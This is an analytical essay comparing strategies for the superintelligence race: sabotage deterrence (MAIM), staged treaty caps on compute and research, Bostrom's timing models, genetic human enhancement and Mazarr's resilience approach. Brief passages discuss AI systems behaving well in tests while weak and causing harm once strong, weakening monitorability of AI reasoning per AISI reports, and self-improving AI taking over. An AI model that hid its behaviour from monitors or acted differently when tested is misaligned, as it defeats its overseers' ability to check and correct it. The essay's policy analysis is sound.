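In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney estimates the probability that MAIM is correct as a forecast in the case where the United States leads. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would use sabotage to delay the American effort by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that America would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen.

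The same figures imply about a 17 per cent chance that China carries out damaging attacks and America does not back down. Anyone who recommends MAIM has to accept that risk, though some of it would exist without a formal policy. The numbers are one analyst's judgement, and are mainly useful for showing how many conditions must hold for MAIM to work.

The first step in the argument, that states will see a rival's AI project as a grave threat, may be the weakest. Many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, as Delaney notes, and in early 2026 Mazarr saw no sign that either government expected a sudden, decisive change. Leaders who do not see a threat will not risk a war to prevent it, which makes an early war less likely but also weakens deterrence. Russia might react differently. It has little hope of catching up in AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja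 suggest that it might choose outright war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their best models. The state that leads in AI might also attack. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, considers wars fought to secure an advantage in AI as well as wars fought to deny one to a rival.

Two of the RAND critics have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr proposes that the great powers promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest making those programmes better able to survive an attack.

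### Could the same threat stop human enhancement?

Threatening sabotage would probably not deter states from pursuing embryo selection or heritable genome editing, mainly because both are slow. Suppose a national programme has a 30 per cent chance of success. Its rivals would have about twenty years to copy it, so they might put the loss from its success at 5 instead of 100. Their expected loss is then 1.5, so even covert sabotage, with its loss of 2, would leave them worse off.

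An enhancement programme also offers no good target for sabotage. Fertility treatment takes place in many ordinary clinics, and most of their patients have nothing to do with any national programme. The nearest thing to a data centre is the database that links people's genes to their test scores, but a clinic needs only the formula derived from it, which fits in a small file that anyone can copy. Tampering with embryos would also harm children, whereas an attack on a remote data centre might hurt nobody. Once the programme's children were born, a rival could stop it from taking effect only by attacking people.

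Brain-computer interfaces are more exposed to sabotage because they rely on software and a small number of manufacturers. A rival might try to disrupt production or hack the devices. But an attack on implants already in use would first harm the people who have them, many of them paralysed patients. If those people were soldiers, their government would probably treat the sabotage as an attack on its armed forces. Against any of these programmes, a rival would do better to threaten trade sanctions or limits on the sale of laboratory equipment. With the genetic methods, it would have years to see whether these threats worked.

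## The case for staged restrictions until safety research catches up

Under staged restrictions, governments would agree on the limits in advance, whereas deterrence by sabotage leaves each government to judge for itself when a rival has gone too far.

In 2009, Shulman discussed the worry that an intelligence explosion might happen too fast for people to supervise or even think through. Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong compared AI with nuclear weapons. When a country acquires nuclear weapons, its rivals can usually tolerate the threat, because deterrence has been stable and the established nuclear powers protect their allies. With AI, the danger begins during development. A project could cause a global disaster by accident, or succeed and let one state dominate the rest.

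Besides secret cheating, Shulman and Armstrong gave other reasons to expect agreement to be harder to reach. Ordinary AI brings large economic and medical gains, and few governments would give those up to avoid a distant and unfamiliar danger. An outright ban would need strong evidence of a high risk in the near future, and verifying compliance would require intrusive monitoring of scientists and computers. There is little historical evidence on whether leaders would accept such a bargain. Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone, but their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely unlikely, so their leaders never had to choose between a decisive weapon and a serious risk of destroying the world.

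### Four premises

The argument for staging runs roughly as follows.

1. The leading state gets most of the gains from advanced AI, while a serious accident would harm everyone.
2. Safety work takes time, and a race does not allow enough of it.
3. Governments can lift a limit later, but they may be unable to undo the release of a dangerous system.
4. Small agreements build the trust that larger ones need.

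A country may skip safety tests even when it knows the danger, because the leader keeps the gains. Suppose that skipping a year of tests raises its chance of winning the race by 10 percentage points and the chance of a global disaster by 1 point. If it values winning at 100 and a disaster at -500, skipping the tests brings an expected gain of 10 and an expected loss of 5. But if its rival also skips them, neither country is more likely to win, the risk of disaster rises by 2 points, and each has an expected loss of 10. Both would avoid that loss if they agreed to run the tests and kept the agreement.

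Shulman and Armstrong gave a practical reason why speed and safety conflict. More computing power speeds up research by letting AI systems run faster or in more copies, but people can then no longer follow the work in detail. They thought it very probable that developers could avoid disaster if they had plenty of time and made a careful, centralised effort.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that governments should act before a dangerous system exists, because a company that has spent a fortune building one will be under great pressure to use it, and someone may leak or steal it.

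The premise about trust is the least secure, though arms control offers some support for it. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests, which were hard to detect, and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap those at 150 kilotons. But eleven years passed between the two treaties, and states may not have that long to agree on limits for AI.

### A draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a full treaty text and described one way governments might build up to it.

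| Stage | What governments would do | Limits on building AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets; start tracking chips | None |
| 2 | Open secure channels between officials; exchange confidential yearly reports on the most important systems; announce large training runs in advance | None |
| 3 | Negotiate the main limits and test ways of checking them | First commitments |
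| 4 | Bring the treaty into force | Caps on training, chips and research |
| 5 | Work on safety, unemployment, misuse and concentration of power | The same, adjusted as conditions change |
| 6 | Develop superintelligence using the solutions found | Continuing safeguards |

The line of communication that Trump and Xi agreed to open in September 2026 would fit into stage two. Stage four is much further off, since Trump rejected even a coordinated slowdown that month.

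The treaty's main limits apply to compute, the processing power used to train or run AI. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller projects would need no permission. Existing models could stay in use, but developers could use no more than 10²³ operations to train them further.

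These limits are strict enough to ban any new model the size of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods will probably have made models of any given size more capable by the time a treaty takes effect.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia model, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running constantly at full rated speed, they would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster could not easily break the ban. But it could pass 10²² operations in about a week without the required approval.

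The draft treaty also restricts research. Scher and colleagues say this is normally a bad idea but necessary here. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁵ operations to train would fit under the cap in a little over two years, and people might eventually be able to train a dangerous model on home computers. The treaty would therefore restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered computers, and on better AI chips. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery could continue.

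The draft assumes that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That assumption already looks out of date. AI now does much of the engineering at the leading companies, so a treaty would also have to control what existing models do, and Scher and colleagues say this would require more invasive measures.

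Staging makes limits easier to accept politically, but its main weakness is that AI keeps improving while governments phase them in. Staging registration within the treaty has the same problem. Governments could register data centres with more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days, and those with more than 10,000 over the next thirty. This would be easier for inspectors to manage, but it would give owners of smaller centres more time to hide their chips.

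### Aguirre's caps

Aguirre proposes two hard caps, one on the computation used to train a system and another on how fast it can run. The speed limit matters because a model that runs a hundred times faster can do a hundred times as much work in a day. Chips could help enforce the speed limit. For example, a chip might need fresh permission after a set number of operations, and a regulator could switch it off by refusing. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so he expects enforcement to depend mainly on those companies.

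He thinks such caps could probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but admits that they would not stop human-level AI unless they were quite low, so he relies on the law for that. Companies would be liable for any harm caused by AI that combined high autonomy, broad abilities and high intelligence, even if they had not been careless, and in some cases their leaders could face criminal charges. AI that lacked one of these properties would face lighter rules. He hopes companies would then avoid building AI with all three until they could make it safe.

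Aguirre's plan interferes less with science than the Scher draft does, but it would probably not last as long. He accepts that better algorithms could force governments to lower the caps, or could make the caps useless.

### What safety research would have to show

Scher and colleagues would consider lifting the limits once researchers had been solving problems in alignment (making AI reliably do what people intend) for years and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring.

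Good results on existing models may not carry over to more powerful ones. Shulman and Armstrong warned that a system might behave well in tests while it is weak and cause harm once it is strong. A convincing safety record would therefore include forecasts of how new models will behave, made before training and proved correct over several generations. When Scher and colleagues wrote, nobody could confidently predict even a new model's capabilities.

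Until alignment works, developers depend on monitoring. They commonly have one AI read another's actions and written reasoning, so that they can stop the second before it does harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, interviewed 25 experts about this kind of oversight for a May 2026 report, introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* By December it had test results from unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make AI possible to monitor were weakening, some of them faster than expected. The summary in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "Alignment is not solved" and mentions an incident during the institute's own testing.

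The case for lifting the limits depends on outsiders confirming that a method has worked, which they cannot do if they cannot tell whether the models are trustworthy. Weaker monitoring makes this harder to tell, though it does not prove that the models have become less trustworthy. On this evidence, the Scher draft's ending condition is at least several years away and may be getting harder to meet.

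### Would the same limits suit human enhancement?

The argument for restricting advanced AI applies only partly to heritable genome editing. A failed editing programme would not harm people in rival countries, so the fear of a shared disaster gives states no reason to coordinate. The case for limits rests on protecting children who cannot consent, and one country can impose such limits without waiting for the others.

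Safety research on human enhancement would take even longer than safety research on AI. Scientists would have to follow the first enhanced children into adulthood to find out whether they were healthy and whether the enhancement had worked. Three rounds of trials, each with a twenty-year wait, would take sixty years.

Mistakes would also spread slowly. If 1,000 people carry a harmful edit in one copy of a gene, and each has two children with a partner who lacks it, about 1,000 of the 2,000 children will inherit the edit. By contrast, a company could copy a faulty AI model onto thousands of machines in a day. A government could therefore begin with a small trial of gene editing and stop if problems appeared, although it could not undo the harm to people already born. Embryo selection needs less caution than editing because it does not alter DNA.

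Aguirre points out that militaries have chosen not to create armies of genetically engineered soldiers, though this is probably possible and nobody has stopped them. He takes this as evidence that great powers can decline a dangerous technology. But such soldiers would take about twenty years to grow up, and a government that expected superintelligence within five years would find it much harder to resist.

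### What would delay cost?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. A superintelligence that could cure disease and ageing might save most of them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) bases the strongest case against a long pause on this possibility.

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. With superintelligence, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone. Launching it now, rather than never, increases life expectancy if

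(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

Governments can also delay launching AI until it is safer. In Bostrom's timing models, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and research reduces it slowly. In these models, each person has a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. If launching now carries a 20 per cent risk, waiting a year improves the average person's chances of survival only if safety research cuts the risk to below about 18 per cent.

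Assuming a yearly death rate of 1 in 40 overstates the harm of a short delay. That rate would mean about 200 million deaths a year in a world of 8.2 billion people, more than three times the real number. With the real figure, a year's delay would be worthwhile if research reduced the risk from 20 per cent to just under 19.4 per cent.

Bostrom also counts only people alive now. He leaves future generations for later work, and cites his own 2003 finding that even very long delays can be worthwhile if humanity's survival is at stake. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the case for speed even on personal grounds. In *Full speed ahead* he notes that he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

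Limits on general-purpose AI need not stop medical progress either, since both the Scher draft and Aguirre's plan leave room for AI built for medicine. If such tools were about to slow ageing sharply, far fewer people would die while waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if people expected age-related decline to slow by 90 per cent within five years, a fifty-year wait would lead to no more deaths than a wait of less than ten years does now.

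### Pause now, or just before launch?

For many of the settings Bostrom considers, the best plan is to move quickly until human-level AI exists and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely, rather than launch as soon as possible. He expects safety research to advance fastest at that point, because researchers can study the real system and get help from it. They would keep testing the system during the pause, launching early if it passed and waiting longer if it failed. This is also a staged restriction, but it begins much later than the one in the Scher draft.

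Scher and colleagues want to stop sooner because nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system. They also doubt that early human-level AI would be reliable enough to help make its successors safe.

As with Amodei's slowdown, the leading country could pause for longer than its lead only if its rivals agreed. Governments would have to negotiate that agreement before they reached the dangerous point, even if they did not plan to invoke it until then. The early stages of the Scher plan would therefore be useful to both sides of this dispute.

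### Would limits help the least scrupulous?

A country that stops alone may hand the lead to someone less careful. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced limits elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The proposed treaty would cover the whole world. Only members could buy AI chips freely, and a country that tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. Like Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the treaty would rely on the threat of attack, but it would publish the limits, so states would have a clearer idea of what might provoke one. Striking a nuclear power would be no less dangerous than under MAIM.

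The treaty also lets countries keep their chips, which makes breakout easier. Breakout means leaving or breaking an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. If the chips and the factories that make them were destroyed, a country that cheated might need ten years or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the AI services that run on the chips. Scher and colleagues decided to keep the chips and rely on inspectors to catch cheating in time.

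### Could ending the limits cause a sudden jump?

Limits on training alone might only postpone the danger. Suppose a cap lasts five years, and each year training methods become three times as efficient and the world's stock of chips doubles. When the cap ends, developers would have 32 times as many chips and methods 243 times as efficient, allowing nearly 7,800 times as much effective training, and they could use it all at once.

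The Scher draft would prevent much of this build-up by restricting research on training methods and chips, and by letting the treaty's council limit chip production. Aguirre's caps apply mainly to hardware, so more progress could accumulate while they are in force. Under either plan, governments could raise the cap in small steps, testing the resulting models before each further increase. They would have to trust each other not to rush ahead once the limits were loosened.

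### Could the limits last for ever?

The Scher draft sets exact numerical limits but no measurable test for ending them. It has no expiry date, and any change needs the consent of both the United States and China. Either government could therefore keep the limits in place indefinitely if it expected to fall behind once the race resumed. Any member could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips.

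The members would meet every three years to review the treaty but would not have to change it. Scher and colleagues accept a halt that could last decades, because alignment may be very difficult and leaders can always end a long halt early. An expiry date would prevent a permanent ban, but every country would then know when to be ready to race.

The disagreement is sharpest if safety research stalls. In Bostrom's models, waiting then brings little benefit, so it is better to launch unless the risk is extremely high. Scher and colleagues would keep the limits in place. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a treaty of unlimited duration in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As Bostrom notes, they seem to want superintelligence eventually, and they propose getting research moving again by creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world reach it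 safely.

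## The case for enhancing people before building smarter machines

Yudkowsky and Soares want to enhance human intelligence because they doubt that today's researchers could solve alignment, however long a treaty held AI back. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for their book, they write that alignment is probably solvable, but that people at today's level of intelligence cannot reliably tell a real solution from an imagined one. Alchemists had the same trouble with turning lead into gold, but their mistakes did not endanger everyone else. A first failure to align a superintelligence might leave no chance to try again.

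Many AI researchers hope to have AI solve the alignment problem instead. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem the best human researchers cannot would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Enhanced people would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else, and would need to be only a step or two smarter than Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann.

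Governments would first shut down the development of more advanced AI, and a large number of enhanced researchers would then work on alignment for years or decades. Yudkowsky and Soares say these researchers could not win a race against AI companies, so the shutdown has to come first. They see enhancement as the most promising of several uses for a halt, and would join people who oppose enhancement in calling for a halt.

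The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has developed the argument furthest. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), he spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before concluding that neither he nor anyone else was intelligent enough to solve AI alignment. He now promotes genetic methods of enhancement and has in mind gains of 30 to 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius, though it is disputed whether any method could achieve this. If alignment proved too hard even for enhanced researchers, he hopes they might find ways to keep a ban on AI in force or improve how societies make decisions.

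### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen set out his case in November 2025 in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. (HIA is human intelligence amplification, his term for enhancement, and X-risk is the risk of human extinction.) He begins with a test from *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), designed to expose an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. If someone thinks that raising intelligence would be bad overall, and that lowering it would be bad too, they need to explain why the present level happens to be the best one, because only a few of the possible levels could be better than the levels just above and below them.

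Benson-Tilsen applies this to the danger from AI. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce that danger and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be ideal, so making people more intelligent would probably help. He admits this is not really a proof.

His first step is open to doubt. Bostrom and Ord asked about all the long-term consequences, and almost everyone agrees that lower intelligence would be bad overall. It is less obvious that lower intelligence would increase the danger from AI in particular, because a less intelligent humanity might take centuries to build superintelligence, or never build it. Anyone who believes this can consistently hold that raising intelligence makes the danger worse.

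Bostrom and Ord note that the reversal test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain the best one. If the safest average IQ were 10 points above today's, a small rise would help, but a rise of 50 points would overshoot it by 40.

Opponents can also object that the change itself would be disruptive. Bostrom and Ord answer with a thought experiment in which a poison in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and everyone takes a gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later the poison begins to clear, and intelligence will rise unless someone adds more poison. Hardly anybody would add more, which suggests that people do not think the disruption would outweigh the benefits. But in this scenario the rise is gradual and everyone shares it. Neighbouring countries might be much more worried if only one country's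 water cleared.

Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought. For AI risk, it gives at most a weak reason to favour enhancement, and the case depends on what the enhanced people would do.

### Do good outcomes need more ideas?

Benson-Tilsen also argues that doing good is usually harder than doing harm. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, it is easier to build an AI that causes havoc than one that benefits people. Someone who only wants powerful AI can rely on trial and error, but someone who wants safe superintelligence may get only one attempt and has to understand the problem beforehand. Extra intelligence should therefore help careful developers more than careless ones.

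In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he himself lists ways enhancement might backfire. He does not believe all of them, though he says some worry him. The main objection is that each additional genius may help alignment less than AI development, even if alignment needs good ideas more. AI developers can test ideas on working systems, combine the successful ones and divide the work among many people. Most of the important alignment problems, however, will appear only in systems that do not exist yet. Progress on alignment often consists of showing that an approach cannot work, and each researcher has to learn those results before finding a better approach.

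Suppose that alignment needs another 40 years of work at the present pace and dangerous AI needs 20. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, alignment would take 20 years and dangerous AI would take 10. AI would still come first, and it would arrive ten years sooner. To reverse the order, enhancement would have to speed up alignment more than twice as much as it sped up AI. If governments had already stopped AI development, any speedup in alignment research would help, which is the best reason for halting development first.

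Modest enhancement might be worse than none. On the same list, Benson-Tilsen suggests that alignment gains mainly from a few extremely intelligent people, whereas AI development also gains from many who are fairly intelligent. Weaker methods will probably be ready first. A commenter on *New cause area*, his March 2026 appeal for more work on enhancement, pointed out that reducing exposure to lead can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen welcomed the idea but replied that humanity particularly needs more exceptionally intelligent people. If his worry is right, a state that raised its whole population's IQ by a few points might speed up AI well before it produced anyone able to make AI safe.

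### Would abundance weaken the motive to build AI?

People want advanced AI partly because it might cure diseases, provide cheap energy and make everyone richer. Benson-Tilsen argues that millions of human geniuses could do much of this, leaving less reason to risk building dangerous AI. A richer society could also afford to watch AI developers more closely, and its government would be better able to negotiate treaties.

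He has since played down the first effect, writing in his 2026 *FAQ* on whether genetic enhancement would come too late that it is presumably not very large, because many people who build AI want money, power or status. Governments also want to beat their rivals, and abundance would not remove that motive. Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins", and a richer United States would still fear a Chinese lead. Enhanced workers would produce nothing for decades, while AI companies are already selling their products. Until then, supporters of enhancement could offer only the promise of abundance. That promise might still help a government justify a halt in AI development to voters who worry about losing new medicines.

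### How enhancement could make the AI race worse

*HIA and X-risk part 2* divides AI research roughly into "Red" research, which uses large training runs and ideas that already work, and "Blue" research, which searches for new theory. Governments can detect the power supplies, chips and cooling that a large training run needs, but a theorist needs only an ordinary computer and some colleagues. Enhancement would probably speed up the theorists more, because they depend most on difficult ideas.

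Enhanced theorists could undermine the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, because they might find better training methods sooner, and better methods let more capable models fit under the treaty's cap on computation. If these theorists doubled the pace of discovery, a dangerous model would fit under the cap in half the time. The draft treaty restricts research into such methods, but inspectors would find this research much harder to police than data centres.

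Regulation would probably not speed up to match. Explaining a danger to officials and voters takes patience and legwork more than brilliance, and most of the adults who had to be persuaded would not be enhanced. Benson-Tilsen also suspects that control could fail quite suddenly, once researchers became better at evading the rules than regulators were at enforcing them, which he compares to tax evasion.

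Even before any enhanced person started work, countries might quarrel over whether to allow enhancement, and the quarrel could prevent them from agreeing on AI. A government that defied international pressure over enhancement might also defy limits on AI. A government that forced parents to enhance their children might later force those children to work on its AI programme.

Benson-Tilsen's most important warning for strategic stability is that a regime might rush its AI programme because a rival was enhancing its people and not sharing the method. Suppose China began a national enhancement programme in 2030 that would produce its first researchers in 2055. If the United States copied it five years later, it would get its own researchers in 2060, but AI would offer a way to overtake China before 2055. The long delay gives a rival time to respond, but also a deadline. If both countries had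 agreed to halt AI, the temptation to break the agreement would grow as the first enhanced children reached adulthood.

This is conjecture, and he gives no historical example. It is plausible, however, because the losing side might restart its AI work even without believing that enhancement would work, if it thought falling behind was the greater risk. Sharing the method early would remove most of the reason to restart. Benson-Tilsen assumes that anyone who wants enhancement will be able to get it, and he would like the technology to appear first in a liberal, diverse democracy. But a government that had paid for the research to gain an advantage would have little reason to share the method.

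The team of geniuses that Yudkowsky and Soares describe raises a similar problem. They accept that people may reasonably fear a power grab, and would guard against one by choosing visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and placing them in a well-designed institution. A foreign government might trust such a team if it were international, but would hardly trust one that worked for its main rival.

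Hostility could also spread beyond governments. A commenter on *New cause area* imagined Bulgaria embracing enhancement while Romania banned it, and predicted that Bulgarians would come to treat Romanians as inferiors. Benson-Tilsen replied that enhanced children would vary so much, and come from such different backgrounds, that no clear line would separate them from other children. This is a fair answer about groups within one country, but it is weaker when a national border separates the people who had access from those who did not.

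### Would more intelligent people be wiser?

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* objected that millions of living people have IQs above 145, yet almost none are trying to reduce the danger from AI. Ten years ago, the commenter argued, one could explain this by saying they had never thought about it, but now it seems that intelligence does little for strategic judgement. Enhancement might therefore create harder strategic problems without making anyone better at solving them. Benson-Tilsen's own list includes a comparison with a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

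The evidence about today's high scorers is ambiguous. Some may recognise the danger but neglect it, which would be poor judgement, while others may have considered it and concluded that it is small. Either explanation is a difficulty for the strategy, because enhanced people might also decline to work on the problem.

Benson-Tilsen hopes that more intelligent leaders of AI companies would see the danger and stop. He argues that even clever people find it hard to deceive themselves about a threat that is close and concrete, and that understanding a threat better makes it feel more concrete. For example, someone who understands how viruses spread will recoil from a used needle. His hope is harder to sustain for AI, because company leaders disagree about a risk that nobody has yet seen, whereas the risk from a used needle is well understood.

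Benson-Tilsen replied to the commenter that he was still thinking the question through, but expected to conclude that enhancement would be very valuable and that it would also be important to raise enhanced children well and find ways of influencing other traits. Part of his answer in the *FAQ* is to enhance enough people that some turn out to be wise as well as intelligent, since wisdom is probably harder to enhance. If one person in a thousand had the necessary judgement, and it were unrelated to intelligence, 10,000 enhanced people would include about ten who had it, and a million would include about a thousand. A small secret programme would therefore be unlikely to produce enough such people, and a large one would be more likely to alarm rivals.

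### Is there enough time?

Benson-Tilsen concedes that genetic enhancement is "almost totally useless" if dangerous AI arrives within 15 years. He has in mind AI that can improve itself and would probably take over the world soon afterwards. A commenter on *New cause area* estimated that an enhanced child would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. The methods also have to be developed first. A participant in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong genetic enhancement technically possible in five to ten years. If work on that scale began now, the first enhanced researchers would be ready between about 2051 and 2061. Another participant guessed that it would take around 50 years, because society would want to see one lightly modified generation grow up healthy before attempting larger changes.

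Benson-Tilsen replies in the *FAQ* that nobody should be certain AI will come so soon, and that even a small chance of a long wait makes the work worthwhile. Suppose that dangerous AI has the same chance of arriving every year, and that enhancement would end the danger in 40 years if people hurried or in 50 if they did not. The benefit of hurrying is the chance that AI arrives between those two dates. He calculates this benefit for annual chances of 5 and 10 per cent, and the other two rows use the same calculation.

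| Yearly chance of dangerous AI | Even odds by | Chance it has not arrived after 40 years | After 50 years | Reduction in risk from hurrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent (a fairly effective halt) | Year 69 | 66.9 per cent | 60.5 per cent | 6.4 points |
| 5 per cent | Year 14 | 12.9 per cent | 7.7 per cent | 5.2 points |
| 10 per cent | Year 7 | 1.5 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 1 point |
| 20 per cent | Year 3 | 0.01 per cent | 0.001 per cent | 0.01 points |

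He is right that a one-point reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth a great deal. But the figures assume that enhancement is certain to work. If it had an even chance, every benefit would halve. The benefits also fall very quickly as AI gets closer, and the bottom row is roughly what some specialists now expect. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said in a June 2026 interview introduced by Reed (2026) that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years.

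For anyone who shares Irving's view, nearly all the value of genetic enhancement depends on a halt. If there were a one-in-ten chance of a halt that kept the yearly risk at 1 per cent for 50 years, hurrying would reduce the overall risk by about 0.64 percentage points. That is more than fifty times the benefit in the bottom row.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that a halt comes first, but he compares a halt without a longer-term plan to bailing out a boat and never patching the hull. If enhancement is the only lasting solution, having it a year sooner is worth as much as making the halt last a year longer. He also thinks one more person would make an unusually large difference in such a neglected field, since a newcomer might be the third person working to speed up enhancement, compared with the three-thousandth working on AI safety. Even people who expect AI soon have good reason to support some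 enhancement research now, provided they think a long halt is possible.

Most proposals for slowing AI would end too soon for the enhancement strategy. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe Plan A, a proposal by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues for roughly a decade of slower and more open AI development. A child born when it began would be only about ten when it ended. The best delays in most of Bostrom's models are even shorter. The Scher draft fits the strategy much better because it has no expiry date and could last for decades.

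Benson-Tilsen also disputes the evidence that dangerous AI is close. He argues that today's models gained most of their skills by copying what people had already written, and that they remain well behind people at learning from few examples and forming new concepts. He expects AI to do little for the most important AI research, because writing code was never what held it back. Developments in 2026 have weakened this argument. Amodei attributes most of the recent acceleration in AI progress to AI's help in building its successors, and a commenter on the *FAQ* observed that the leading models now produce strong technical results. The commenter thought AIs might spend many years building their successors before anyone found out how to make the process fast, but the first enhanced researchers would be ready in time only if that took about 25 years.

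Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and Benson-Tilsen agrees that a strong adult method would be better if one could arrive within a couple of decades. He doubts that it could without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Geneticists can already compare the genes and test scores of many living people, but nobody has similar data on what makes an adult brain more intelligent. Researchers would therefore have to try one treatment after another, and might wait a year or more for each result. Adult brains are also less flexible than children's, and the skull and the blood-brain barrier make it hard to deliver drugs, cells or electrodes throughout the brain. He thinks each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes in a brain-computer interface could take several years, and that large gains in intelligence might need several such increases.

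Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI built only for biology might speed up the search. The Scher draft would allow AI for medical research, so a halt need not rule this out. One commenter on *New cause area* would reverse the strategy by building safe superintelligence first and then using it to enhance people. That would avoid the delay, but today's researchers would have to solve the problem that Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen think is beyond them.

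## The case for limited restraint and resilience

Enhancing human intelligence before building advanced AI would require halting AI development for decades, and the American and Chinese governments have not agreed to any halt. Supporters of limited restraint therefore assume that AI development will continue. They think rival states can still make war less likely by reassuring each other, accepting a few narrow limits and becoming harder to hurt.

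### Mazarr's alternative to sabotage

Mazarr, one of the RAND critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. MAIM, by contrast, is based on the assumption that one state might suddenly pull so far ahead that its rivals would have to attack or submit. Mazarr thinks progress will be slower in biology and strategic decision-making, because results there depend on chance and on many interacting causes. He reports that Chinese experts also tend to see the contest as gradual, and think that spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

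If he is right, a rival will never face a single moment when it must act or lose its chance. The danger will come from a series of separate emergencies, such as a terrorist making a new germ with AI's help, a cyberattack on a power grid, or an AI system causing unintended harm. Few of these would come from another great power, so bombing its data centres would not prevent them.

His strategy has four parts, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium.

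1. **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They might also work together against dangers that both fear, such as AI-designed biological weapons, and avoid using new AI abilities in ways that suggest a plan to dominate.
2. **Intelligence.** Each government would learn as much as it could about foreign AI programmes, watch for accidents and misuse, and improve its ability to trace attacks. Mazarr expects this to become more important than spying on armed forces.
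3. **Keeping up.** The United States would go on investing in AI and in its use, because a country that falls far behind may do something desperate.
4. **Resilience.** The country would disperse, conceal and defend its AI industry and keep spare capacity. It would also protect power grids and other essential services, greatly improve cybersecurity, train the public, and practise running services when some of their systems have failed.

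Mazarr considers resilience the most important part of this approach. He concedes that promises are not enough because there is too little trust, and regards them as a base for later measures.

Resilience can make waiting a better choice than attacking. In the earlier example, a rival had a 60 per cent chance of building superintelligence, and a cyberattack brought an expected loss of 20. If the rival's success would mean a loss of 100, the expected loss from waiting is 60, and an attack that was sure to work would be worthwhile. If the threatened state has kept up in AI and protected its essential services, so that it would lose only 30, the expected loss from waiting falls to 18, and the state does better to wait. If the rival has also dispersed its data centres, so that an attack would work only half the time, attacking would avoid an expected loss of only 9.

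A government can build resilience by itself, without trusting anyone or letting inspectors in. The same preparations help against a rival, a terrorist or a runaway AI. This breadth matters if the political scientist James Fearon is right that AI's main threat to national security is its potential to give small groups weapons of mass destruction and new ways to turn a society against itself.

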